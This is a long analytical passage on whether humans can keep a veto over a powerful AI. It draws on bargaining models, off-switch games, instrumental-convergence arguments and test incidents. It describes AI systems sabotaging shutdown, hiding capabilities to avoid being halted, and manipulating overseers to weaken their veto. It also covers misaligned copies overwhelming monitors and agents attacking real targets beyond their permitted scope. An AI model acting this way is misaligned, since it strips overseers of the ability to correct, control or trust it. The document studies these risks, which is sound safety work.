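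The council never makes a mistake. Keeping half of the decisions and losing one percentage point a year is worth exactly as much to it as an immediate confrontation. Each concession is too small to fight over, but it leaves the council slightly weaker when the next demand arrives.

The outcome changes if the AI's strength depends more or less on its share of decisions. The table uses Fearon's formulas with the same cost and discount factor. The left column shows how much the AI's chance of winning rises when its share grows by ten percentage points from near an even split.

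| Increase in the AI's chance of winning | AI starts with 35% of decisions | AI starts with 50% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | ends with 70% | ends with 70% |
| 10 points | ends with 100% | ends with 100% |
| 20 points | ends with 10% | ends with 100% |

In the top row, authority stays divided. With each concession the council loses some decisions but little strength, so it becomes more willing to fight for what it has left, and the demands stop. In the bottom row, each concession changes the balance of strength so much that whoever is ahead gets further ahead. Fearon finds that this contrast holds for nearly any bargaining procedure that lets both sides fight instead of accepting a deal, provided the division keeps moving in one direction. In the middle row, the state that makes the demands wins everything, but a different procedure could produce a different result.

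Here the polarization comes from the strength that authority brings, rather than from an owner's promises to her employee, as it did in repeated delegation. Drafters have some control over how much strength the AI gains. If the AI decides which runs to suspend but humans operate the switches that cut the power, giving it more authority adds little to its chance of winning a confrontation. An AI that gains physical control of another cluster each time its authority expands is closer to the bottom row.

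Even a stable division may move if the AI becomes more capable. Suppose a better model's chance of winning is ten percentage points higher at every division. In the top row, the AI's share of decisions at the resting point then rises from 70 percent to 90, and a fifteen-point improvement raises it to 100. So an arrangement could be stable at one level of capability and leave humans with no decisions at the next.

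#### What a veto on changes adds

In Fearon's main model, the state that makes the demands can take another small share without the other's consent. The council in the cluster example has to approve changes to the AI's remit, which should make it harder to expand in small steps. In a footnote, Fearon conjectures that if both sides must agree to any change, a division will last as long as neither side would rather fight than live with it forever.

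That condition depends on the balance of strength. If the AI holds half of the decisions, has an even chance of winning a confrontation and would lose 10 points a year by fighting, then fighting is worth 40 points to it, less than the 50 it already has. If its chance of winning rises to 70 percent, fighting is worth 60. The council can still refuse to widen the AI's remit, but refusing may now start a confrontation. The veto therefore protects the council against small steps only while the AI would lose more by ignoring it than by obeying it.

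Fearon also considers territory that the two sides cannot divide finely. If they are patient enough, either state will fight rather than make even the smallest possible concession, because a concession of any fixed size reduces its strength in every later round. The existing division lasts if both sides prefer it to war, and they fight if one does not. A treaty could apply this by allowing changes to the AI's remit only in large packages. The council would have a strong reason to reject each package, which would make gradual loss of authority less likely but deadlock and confrontation more likely.

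Some concessions are decisive because they shift power suddenly. Fearon's examples include a river crossing and the Golan Heights, and the equivalent for an AI might be control of the last switch that humans can operate without its help. In his model, a jump in power of any size can cause war if the dissatisfied side would gain from it and both sides are patient enough. Powell objects that this happens only because one-time losses from war become negligible to a very patient state. He calculates that if war permanently destroys a fifth of the benefits, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to cause war. If he is right, humans should be much more likely to resist one large transfer of power than a dozen small ones that add up to the same amount.

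### Refusing to enter the middle

Humans may decline to hand over any power to AI if they expect a partial handoff to lead to a complete one. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, study societies in which today's decision determines who holds power tomorrow. In a simple example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy that gives it a payoff of 2 a year. A constitutional monarchy would give it 3, but would also make the middle class strong enough to introduce democracy, which would give the elite only 1.

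If the elite keeps absolutism, it gets 2 every year, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. If it reforms, it gets 3 in the first year and 1 in every later year, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). The elite does better by reforming only if δ is below 0.5, meaning it values next year less than half as much as this year. A more patient elite keeps absolutism, even though both it and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy that lasted. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude more generally that people often resist beneficial changes because those changes would lead to further ones.

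Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their example can be applied to it. Humans take the place of the elite, and the three regimes become human-only, mixed and AI-only authority. Humans would like mixed authority best, since it prevents catastrophes and leaves them a veto. But if it gives the AI enough power to take the remaining decisions a year later, patient humans will stay with human-only authority. The analogy is loose, because an AI might not want the remaining decisions and nobody knows the payoffs.

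An effective human veto over the final step would make mixed authority stable. Humans would then get a payoff of 3 every year and would accept the arrangement however patient they were. The veto would have to work even after the AI had received its new powers, because a clause that the AI could ignore by then would change nothing.

Mixed authority could also be stable because AI-only authority would not last. In the general model, an arrangement lasts if none of the alternatives that enough members prefer would last. Suppose the AI gets 2 a year under mixed authority and 3 a year if it takes all the decisions, but independent systems would shut it down a year after it did so, leaving it with nothing. Taking all the decisions is then worth 3 in total, while staying with mixed authority is worth 2/(1 − δ), which is more whenever the discount factor δ is above one third. A patient AI would therefore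 stay, and humans who knew this would be willing to enter mixed authority. This requires that the AI be unable to disable the independent systems when it takes over.

Humans might reasonably enter an unstable arrangement if its collapse is unlikely in any one year. If q is the yearly chance that mixed authority turns into AI-only authority, then with the same payoffs, entering is worthwhile when q is less than (1 − δ)/δ, or about 11 percent when δ is 0.9. Humans would then accept an arrangement they expected to last ten years. They would refuse it if the final loss were much larger than a drop from 2 to 1, as it would be if AI-only authority meant extinction.

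### When the AI no longer needs people

These models take each side's strength as given. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a preprint, asks where human leverage over an AI would come from and when it would run out. It also asks whether people can stay better off than they were before AI only because AI systems need them.

In his model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output per unit of resources that it could keep without human labor, institutions and infrastructure. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most the fraction it would lose without them, which is 1 − θ. If humans need a share x_h of the resources to be as well off as before AI, exchange can keep them above that level only if θ is less than 1 − x_h.

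If humans need a share of 0.2, the limit is 0.8. An AI that produces 100 with human help and 70 without it would give up as much as 30 percent of the resources, so a deal is possible. Once it can produce 85 alone, it will give up no more than 15 percent. Making the AI ten times as productive does not help, because its output with human help and its output alone both rise tenfold. (If keeping human labor and institutions running takes a larger share than x_h, that share sets the limit instead.)

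Humans may fall below their old level well before the limit. The AI would give them a share of at most 1 − θ, and a strong bargainer will give less. In Mohseni's illustrative path, humans need a third of the resources, so the limit on the AI's independence is about 0.67. But because the AI's bargaining power grows along with its independence, exchange fails at about 0.34.

Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can damage the AI's output when bargaining fails. Mohseni adds this to the first kind, so an AI with an independence of 0.9 might still leave humans their share of 0.2 if they could destroy more than a tenth of what it can produce. To preserve this leverage, the damage humans can do has to grow as fast as the AI's output. If they can destroy 10 units, they can threaten a fifth of an AI economy that produces 50 but only a fiftieth of one that produces 500. Kill switches on a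 fixed set of clusters would likewise give humans less leverage as the AI acquired computing capacity elsewhere.

Different groups of people can also hold different amounts of leverage over an AI. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Two rival governments that could each host the monitor's hardware might lose their authority this way, but a joint council that controlled all the hardware would avoid this competition. In one of his numerical examples, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before, even without goodwill from the AI, until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, so they already need a high degree of goodwill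 to stay better off when the AI's independence is 0.5. Humans could therefore keep a veto while most people had no say in how to use it.

### Halting before the balance shifts

In Mohseni's version of the commitment problem, humans and the AI reach an agreement in the first of two periods. Humans can then preserve the agreement by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI, or they can let the transition continue and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt it if they expect the second agreement to be worse for them than the first.

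A halt is wasteful if the more capable AI could have produced enough to make both sides better off. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in the first period to a later division, humans would never halt wastefully, because the AI would offer them enough to make continuing worthwhile.

An AI's goodwill can replace commitment only if it is very strong. Mohseni measures alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on human welfare rather than its own goal. In a numerical example that varies the AI's later independence and bargaining power over a grid, wasteful halts occur in 65 percent of cases when alignment is 0, 86 percent at 0.8, 43 percent at 0.99 and none at 0.998 or above. Halts are more common at 0.8 than at 0 because a moderately aligned AI gives humans a better first agreement, so they have more to lose by going on. This suggests that a pleasant period of mixed authority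 could make people less willing to upgrade the AI, but the percentages depend on the grid and the units of welfare, so they aren't estimates of how often humans would halt.

Humans may keep authority divided if they freeze the AI's capability and leave its powers alone, but if they can stop the shift in power only by shutting the system down, stopping it means taking authority back. According to Mohseni, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that commitment problems and failures of information are unusually likely between humans and AI and could lead to war. Humans might then attack an AI that had done nothing wrong because they could not trust what it would do when it was stronger, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act first.

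Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model. If an AI would lose nothing by seizing control, no peaceful equilibrium exists, since humans who know this will try to shut it down first. But he assumes that a seizure always succeeds, which removes the risk of failure, one of the main reasons an AI might have to keep the peace.

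A policy of halting also affects what humans can learn. Mohseni considers an AI that knows humans will halt it if they find out how capable it is. If the AI would lose less by hiding its abilities than it expects to gain by continuing, and highly capable AIs are fairly rare, every highly capable AI hides its abilities, including the aligned ones. A council that reviews the AI's powers whenever its score on a capability test crosses some threshold would give the AI a reason to do badly on the test. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

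### Many copies and a tipping point

In the models so far, the AI is a single party, but a monitoring system might consist of thousands of copies, some of them modified. Mohseni supposes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a, which a misaligned variant keeps for itself. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty, σq, is smaller than x_a.

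If the monitors are drawn from the AI population, each misaligned variant also weakens the monitoring. If q₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned, misaligned variants die out when they make up less than 1 − x_a/(σq₀) of the population and take over when they make up more.

Suppose aligned variants leave humans a share of 0.2, monitors initially catch 80 percent of misaligned variants (q₀), and each one caught loses half its resources. The expected penalty for misalignment starts at 0.4, and the tipping point is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or half the population. When 30 percent of variants are misaligned, the penalty is 0.28, which still exceeds 0.2, so their numbers shrink. At 60 percent it is only 0.16, and their numbers grow. If misaligned variants become better at hiding and q₀ falls to 50 percent, the tipping point drops to a fifth of the population.

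An arrangement could thus absorb many small failures and then collapse after a slightly larger one. The council could learn little from past recoveries about how close the tipping point was. Monitors from outside the population, whether humans or separately built AIs, would remove the tipping point, because their detection rate would not fall as misalignment spread. They would still have to catch enough misaligned variants to keep the penalty above x_a. Mohseni's assumption about how variants spread fits AIs that compete for resources on their own. It fits less well if developers choose which versions to copy, though he also counts a developer's decision to retire a variant as a penalty.

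### From welfare to authority

Mohseni explicitly assumes the trends that drive his conclusion. He supposes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people, bargains harder and loses relatively less from conflict, while humans lose more. The AI's dependence on people might not end if new tasks for them kept appearing, as some economists think could happen. Mohseni's claim that the AI would eventually have to be almost perfectly aligned also requires a premise he calls insatiable goals. Under this premise, the value the AI gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans.

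His subject is also human welfare under bargaining, and people can have welfare without authority, or authority without welfare. An AI might decide everything and still leave people rich, or it might leave them a working veto over training runs in an economy that had made them poorer. To apply his results to mixed authority, one has to argue that an AI without goodwill obeys a veto only while ignoring it would leave the AI worse off, and that it would be worse off because of the same two kinds of leverage.

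The argument is plausible, but the limit would be different for a veto over a few suspensions a year, which may take much less from the AI than a fifth of all resources. If obeying the veto reduced the AI's output by 2 percent, dependence on people could support it until the AI's independence reached about 0.98. Human authority over a narrow set of decisions could then continue even after exchange no longer kept people as well off as they were before AI. If the veto often blocked the AI's top priorities, dependence would stop supporting it at a much lower level of independence.

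In his appendix, Mohseni supposes that humans value being able to correct the AI, with weight c, and that no gain in consumption would make up for losing this ability completely. Let ρ be the probability that they use full control to correct the AI, and g the value of the AI's goal at the agreed division. When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, humans remain better off than before only if its alignment is at least ρg/(ρg + c).

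With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the required alignment is about 0.17 if humans correct the AI 10% of the time and about 0.64 if they correct it 90% of the time. An AI with little concern for people would therefore tolerate a veto that humans hardly ever used, but would try to remove one they used often. Long acceptance of a rarely used veto is thus weak evidence that the AI would accept frequent correction. The required alignment does not increase with the AI's capability, so this result is more hopeful for shared authority than Mohseni's results on resources.

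### Satiable goals, law and early commitments

An AI with limited wants might have no reason to take what humans have. Mohseni attributes a version of this argument to Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees with respect to consumption. In his calculations for highly independent and powerful AIs, the median alignment required is 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability, but only 0.51 if it doesn't. The argument is weaker for a veto, since even an AI with a modest goal may prefer that nobody interferes with it. It would be stronger if the goal were so easy to satisfy that human corrections rarely got in the way.

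Law might protect humans after they lose their bargaining power. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that they can gain from repeated trade with people. According to Mohseni, they set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". He adds that the rights keep the peace only while the AI gains more from continued trade than from breaking the rules, and the gains from trade shrink as it becomes more independent. The proposal therefore seems best suited to the start of mixed authority, when an AI with something to lose might well tolerate a veto it would otherwise resist.

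Laws could still bind an AI that had nothing to gain from trade, provided someone enforced them. Mohseni answers that the enforcer would have to be another AI, whose own aims would matter, or a constraint inside the AI, which he counts as a form of alignment. This is a fair objection to anyone who proposes law as a substitute for alignment, but it matters less for a plan that relies on both, because an AI built only to enforce a few rules might be easier to align than one that also runs an economy. Kokotajlo's proposal to have AIs keep promises between governments depends on something like this.

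Mohseni recommends that, while humans can still halt the AI's development, they build devices that commit it to future terms. Those terms must also be bargained over, so humans will get better ones if they negotiate before their leverage declines. In the cluster example, the two states might insist from the start that the monitor run only on hardware with switches it cannot reach, and that each more capable version take over only after both states have approved it. The device would still have to constrain later systems, which might be much better than its designers at finding ways around it.

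## Models of an AI's incentive to keep or weaken a human veto

In the bargaining models, an AI obeys a veto because humans could withhold or destroy something it needs. It might also obey because the veto helps it achieve its own goal, and researchers have built several formal models of when that would happen. These models deal only with incentives, meaning what would serve the AI's goal, and an AI may not act on its incentives.

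### The off-switch game

The best-known model is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but is unsure what they are. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Both receive the action's value to the human if the robot takes it, and 0 if the robot shuts down.

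In the cluster example, suppose the monitoring AI is considering cutting the power to an unregistered site, which its remit doesn't allow. Using invented numbers, suppose it thinks the cut would be worth +10 to the council with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks a council that always judges correctly, the value is 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, or 7 on average. If the council decides wrongly 20 percent of the time, the expected value of asking is still 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, so the AI should ask.

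The answer changes if the AI is more confident:

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect council | Ask a council that errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

An AI that is 95 percent sure its action is good expects the fallible council to block a good action 19 percent of the time and to stop a bad one only 4 percent of the time. With this error rate, the AI does better by asking only if it is less than about 89 percent sure. An AI that was 99 percent sure would ask only if the council erred less than 2 percent of the time.

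Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains by deferring if it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer unless she is perfectly rational. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The human's decision is useful to the robot only because it carries information, so if she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

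The AI and the council share a payoff in this game, so in the second row the council is also better off if the AI doesn't ask, provided the AI's confidence is justified. An overconfident AI has the least reason to respect a veto, even though that is when the council most needs one. If the true chance is 70 percent and the AI believes it is 95, it will act without asking and produce an average payoff of 1, when asking would have produced 4.4.

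*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty will ask the human so often that it is hardly useful.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It finds that an AI may then do better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational human, even though it shares her goals.

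In their example, an AI helps a user delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 will refuse, because she would lose 1 on average by running the code. A user with version 2.0 will agree, because she would gain 2 on average. The average over all four cases is 1. Under the best policy, the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This raises the average to 1.75, because a user with version 1.0 no longer blocks legacy code that would have worked.

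If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the AI could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed. But a limited channel can sometimes make the AI defer less than it would if it could report nothing, and giving the human more information can have the same effect.

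A council that cannot absorb a vast technical file on every run can take in only limited information from its monitor. Better summaries would improve the council's decisions, but they wouldn't necessarily give the AI more reason to defer. Garber and colleagues also show that an AI that already knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. A monitor that had read all of the council's evidence and could predict its wishes would be close to this case.

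Their model also assumes that asking carries no penalty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask, so that it doesn't bother the human over safe actions. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines private information on both sides with penalties for asking and for overseeing. In a simple case, an AI that asks about every proposal does worse than one that asks only about the risky ones. The human can no longer infer anything about the risk from its requests, so she may shut down good proposals. A council might therefore prefer to receive a few well-chosen cases, but it would then rely on the monitor to choose them.

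### Why a settled goal makes a veto costly

In all of these games, the AI has the same goal as the human. Another argument allows the AI to have almost any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will share some subgoals, such as staying in operation, because these are useful for nearly any goal.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, August 2026), a preprint, traces this idea from Stephen Omohundro to Nick Bostrom and later mathematical work. Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took special precautions. Bostrom listed several convergent subgoals, including self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues (2021) then proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options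 open. Their theorem concerns optimal behavior under certain symmetries, so it doesn't directly describe trained systems.

Clark applies the argument to vetoes. Suppose an AI has a goal that takes time to achieve, and it treats that goal as settled, which for Clark means that it doesn't expect human intervention to teach it anything or catch its mistakes. A veto can then only lower the value the AI expects to achieve. If full success is worth 100, intervention would lower that to 70, and the council has a 10 percent chance of intervening, the AI expects 97. If the chance of intervention rises to 20 percent, it expects 94.

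Clark admits that this conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, and it is also easy to reach. When Clark gave eight AI models the premises and asked what followed, six of them answered more than half the time that such an AI would have reason to reduce the chance or impact of intervention. An AI model scored the answers. The experiment didn't test whether any of the eight had such a goal or would act on it.

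### How strong the incentive is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test how much follows from instrumental rationality alone. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Faced with any two options, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But Gallow finds that she is weakly biased toward options that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward options that allow more choices later.

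The second bias is the most relevant to a veto. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will certainly choose *a*. Only one of the three possible outcomes involves changing her desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires with probability two thirds. Gallow says this might make her unlikely to let humans shut her down to change her desires.

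Gallow finds no general bias toward survival. If Sia, Gallow's hypothetical AI, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again, she will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also distinguishes two meanings of "incentivised": an agent may benefit from something, or may have good reason to pursue it. Most people would benefit from being billionaires, but few try to become one because of the effort and the risk of failure. Similarly, an AI might benefit from a weaker veto without having good reason to weaken it.

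Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further than Gallow and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the argument by Turner and colleagues on the grounds that what would happen under most variations of an agent's values is little guide to how that agent will behave. It also objects that their conclusion is about avoiding shutdown rather than causing a catastrophe, but this matters less here, since an AI that avoids shutdown already threatens the veto.

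Clark replies to Gallow that the argument about vetoes doesn't rely on random goals. If a goal requires the AI to keep running, an early shutdown makes success less likely, regardless of what most other agents would want. This seems right for a monitor trained to do a lasting job. But Clark concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive, not its size, so Gallow's point about drawbacks and risks still applies.

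In the same example, the veto lowers the AI's expected payoff by 3. An attempt to weaken it would use up 0.5, with a 50 percent chance of recovering 2 and a 10 percent chance of provoking an intervention that lowers the AI's payoff by 30. On Clark's formula, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.1 × (30 − 3) = −2.2, so the AI does better by complying. Complying remains better as long as the chance of provoking the council is above about 2 percent. If the council had only a 1 percent chance of intervening to begin with, the veto would lower the AI's expected payoff by only 0.3, so even an undetectable attempt wouldn't be worth the 0.5 it uses up.

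An AI's incentive to weaken a human veto probably grows with its opportunities to gain power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about others. An AI monitor with a narrow remit and modest abilities would have little reason to act on the incentive, but a far more capable version might have more, even with the same remit and goal.

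### Caring about people without keeping their veto

Clark argues that an AI that cares about people won't necessarily leave them their veto. If its goal is human welfare, destroying humanity would defeat the goal, but people can flourish without being in charge. Suppose the monitor expects the council to cancel some justified suspensions because of political pressure. If those cancellations would harm people, a monitor that cares about people has a reason to want fewer of them. Unless its goal includes people's informed control, the goal gives it no reason to care how the number of cancellations is reduced.

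One reply is that manipulating the people who hold a veto harms them, and an AI that cares about welfare would count that harm. Clark answers that very few people hold the veto. A rough guess is 20,000 staff at AI laboratories and regulators, or about 2.5 millionths of the world's population. If the AI adds up everyone's welfare equally, a gain of one thousandth in the total would be 400 times larger than the loss, even if those staff lost all of their welfare.

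The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of which Clark points out. The AI must deal with the whole world, add up welfare person by person, and count a loss of control as a harm only to the overseers. If 200 people in a town of 10,000 were overseers, they would make up 2 percent of the population, and it would take a larger gain to outweigh their loss. The result also fails if everyone is worse off when their institutions lose control, as many philosophical accounts of autonomy imply, or if the AI treats manipulation as forbidden whatever the benefit. Clark accepts that few developed theories of welfare fit the assumptions, but thinks training may still produce goals that fit them, because developers train AIs on what they can measure.

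The distinction between welfare and a veto is the more convincing part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on these numbers. Evidence that an AI is kind to people is not, by itself, evidence that it will let them overrule it. Clark revised the paper through 45 rounds of criticism by AI models, and does not claim that this was peer review.

Clark also distinguishes two ways an AI can make humans less likely to use a veto. In what Clark calls trust, humans accurately understand what the AI does and still have the power to intervene, but see no need to object. In capture, the AI has damaged their information, their options or their ability to coordinate. The veto goes unused in both cases, and the humans may be unable to tell which has happened. If the AI becomes too complex for them to judge, even an honest one can no longer earn trust in this sense, because they cannot make an informed decision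 not to intervene.

### What would remove the incentive

Designers could try to build an AI that has no reason to weaken the veto. A hard test is a monitor that could do its job better with more power. Suppose it catches 80 of every 100 violations by suspending training runs and would catch 95 if it could also cut off electricity, but the council refuses its request for that power.

#### Uncertainty about the goal

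If the monitor is unsure how much the council values catching violations compared with, say, national sovereignty, the refusal is evidence that catching 15 more violations is not worth the intrusion. The monitor then has a reason to accept the refusal, as in the off-switch game.

This reason weakens as the monitor learns. After ten years of council decisions, it may be confident that a particular refusal reflects a misunderstanding or one delegate's career plans, which puts it in the second row of the table. According to Clark, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the AI could get the same information elsewhere, it might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An AI that is certain of its goal may still value a council that catches its mistakes, but less as it makes fewer of them.

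Whether today's training would produce this kind of uncertainty is also disputed, and Clark regards the question as open. Clark argues that an AI has this uncertainty only if designers define its goal as something unknown that it must learn from people, whereas current methods train models against a fixed measure of success. But Clark concedes that in training on human feedback, people correct a model's errors, which might teach it to expect correction to be useful. Clark also cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that an AI that is roughly willing to accept correction will tend to become more willing.

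#### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that agents meeting certain conditions will often try to influence whether anyone presses their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six assumptions behind the result, including that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by reasoning backward from the end, and cares about tampering with the button only for its results. If such an agent expects to achieve more by staying on, it has reason to prevent shutdown.

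Clark describes Thornley's proposed solution as an agent with incomplete preferences about how long it runs. A person may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds $100 to its offer. Similarly, the AI would have no preference between running for five years and ten, even if it would achieve somewhat more in ten. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay being shut down, but it could still prefer to do better work in whatever time it had.

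This deals with shutdown but not with the refused request, where the monitor compares two futures of the same length and prefers the one in which it catches 95 violations to the one in which it catches 80. Designers could extend the idea so that the monitor also has no preference between futures with different remits. It would then have no reason to resist a refusal, but it would also have no reason of its own to ask for a power that the council would gladly grant, so humans would have to notice the need themselves.

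A remit may also be harder than an off switch to separate from the rest of an AI's goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that an AI's preferences about shutdown be independent of its other preferences, and that the AI neither block a shutdown nor cause one. The monitor's remit affects how well it does its job, and the council may need its honest opinion on that effect. The monitor would then have to explain the benefits of a wider remit without letting them affect its own preferences about the remit.

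#### Valuing correction for its own sake

A more direct approach is to make preserving the council's ability to correct the AI one of the AI's goals. If the monitor values obeying a refusal at 5, it obeys when the wider remit would improve its work by 3, but has a reason to disobey when a crisis or a better model raises that improvement to 8. An ordinary preference for correction may therefore hold for years and fail when the stakes are highest.

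Non-Archimedean utilities would avoid this, because they allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another. The monitor would then never trade the council's authority for better results. But nearly everything it does might slightly change the chance that humans can correct it, so a strict priority could make it neglect its job to attend to those tiny changes. A rule against disobeying the council's refusals or misleading the council would be narrower and probably more practical, though it would have to cover cases its designers didn't foresee.

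The AI would also have to value an informed decision. If it valued only the council's formal right to refuse, an idle veto would satisfy it. The arrangement would also leave the council's mistakes in place. If the council was wrong to refuse the new power, the monitor would keep missing 15 violations in every 100 that it could have caught, and the people who set up the arrangement would have to accept that loss to keep authority divided.

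#### Passing the design on

Other proposals change what the AI gains from each option. Designers could penalize it for acquiring abilities it doesn't need. This would directly address the growth of its remit but might also discourage reasonable requests. Designers could instead make shutdown the AI's goal, so that it would welcome the veto. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discuss this design and, as Clark notes, acknowledge that such an AI might still protect itself from permanent damage during a temporary shutdown. It could also have a reason to provoke a shutdown, which would make it a poor monitor.

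A design that works for one model may not work for the next. Clark reports a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about an AI built to be indifferent to its own shutdown. Such an AI would not make even a small sacrifice to ensure that its successors could be shut down too. If the monitor helped to build its own replacement, the council would have to specify separately that the replacement must allow shutdown, and check each new version for this.

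## Tests and incidents showing whether AI systems stay within their remit

An AI may have an incentive to weaken the human veto and never act on it, or it may exceed its remit without any such incentive, for instance because it misreads an instruction or tries too hard to finish a job. Tests and real incidents therefore give more direct evidence of what current systems do than an analysis of their incentives.

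The first tests to attract wide attention were about shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions conflicted, because the model was told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade later also found that small changes in wording made a large difference, though some models still interfered with the shutdown when explicitly told not to.

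### When the limits were unclear

The same dispute arose again in July 2026, this time with real people as the targets. To compare two simulated computer networks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had seven models try, in 122 runs, to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

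Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations, took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these came from nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, but models that overstepped in 7 percent of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of that result. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, so there were far fewer than 19 independent failures.

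The test setup partly excuses the agents' behavior. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within the rules. But AISI saw similar behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

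Later tests were much less ambiguous. In September, AISI reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which corrupts software other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the model to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

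A second follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined what the model believed about its targets. It recreated the July evaluation in simulation and gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the evaluation. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it agreed that attacking would harm real people.

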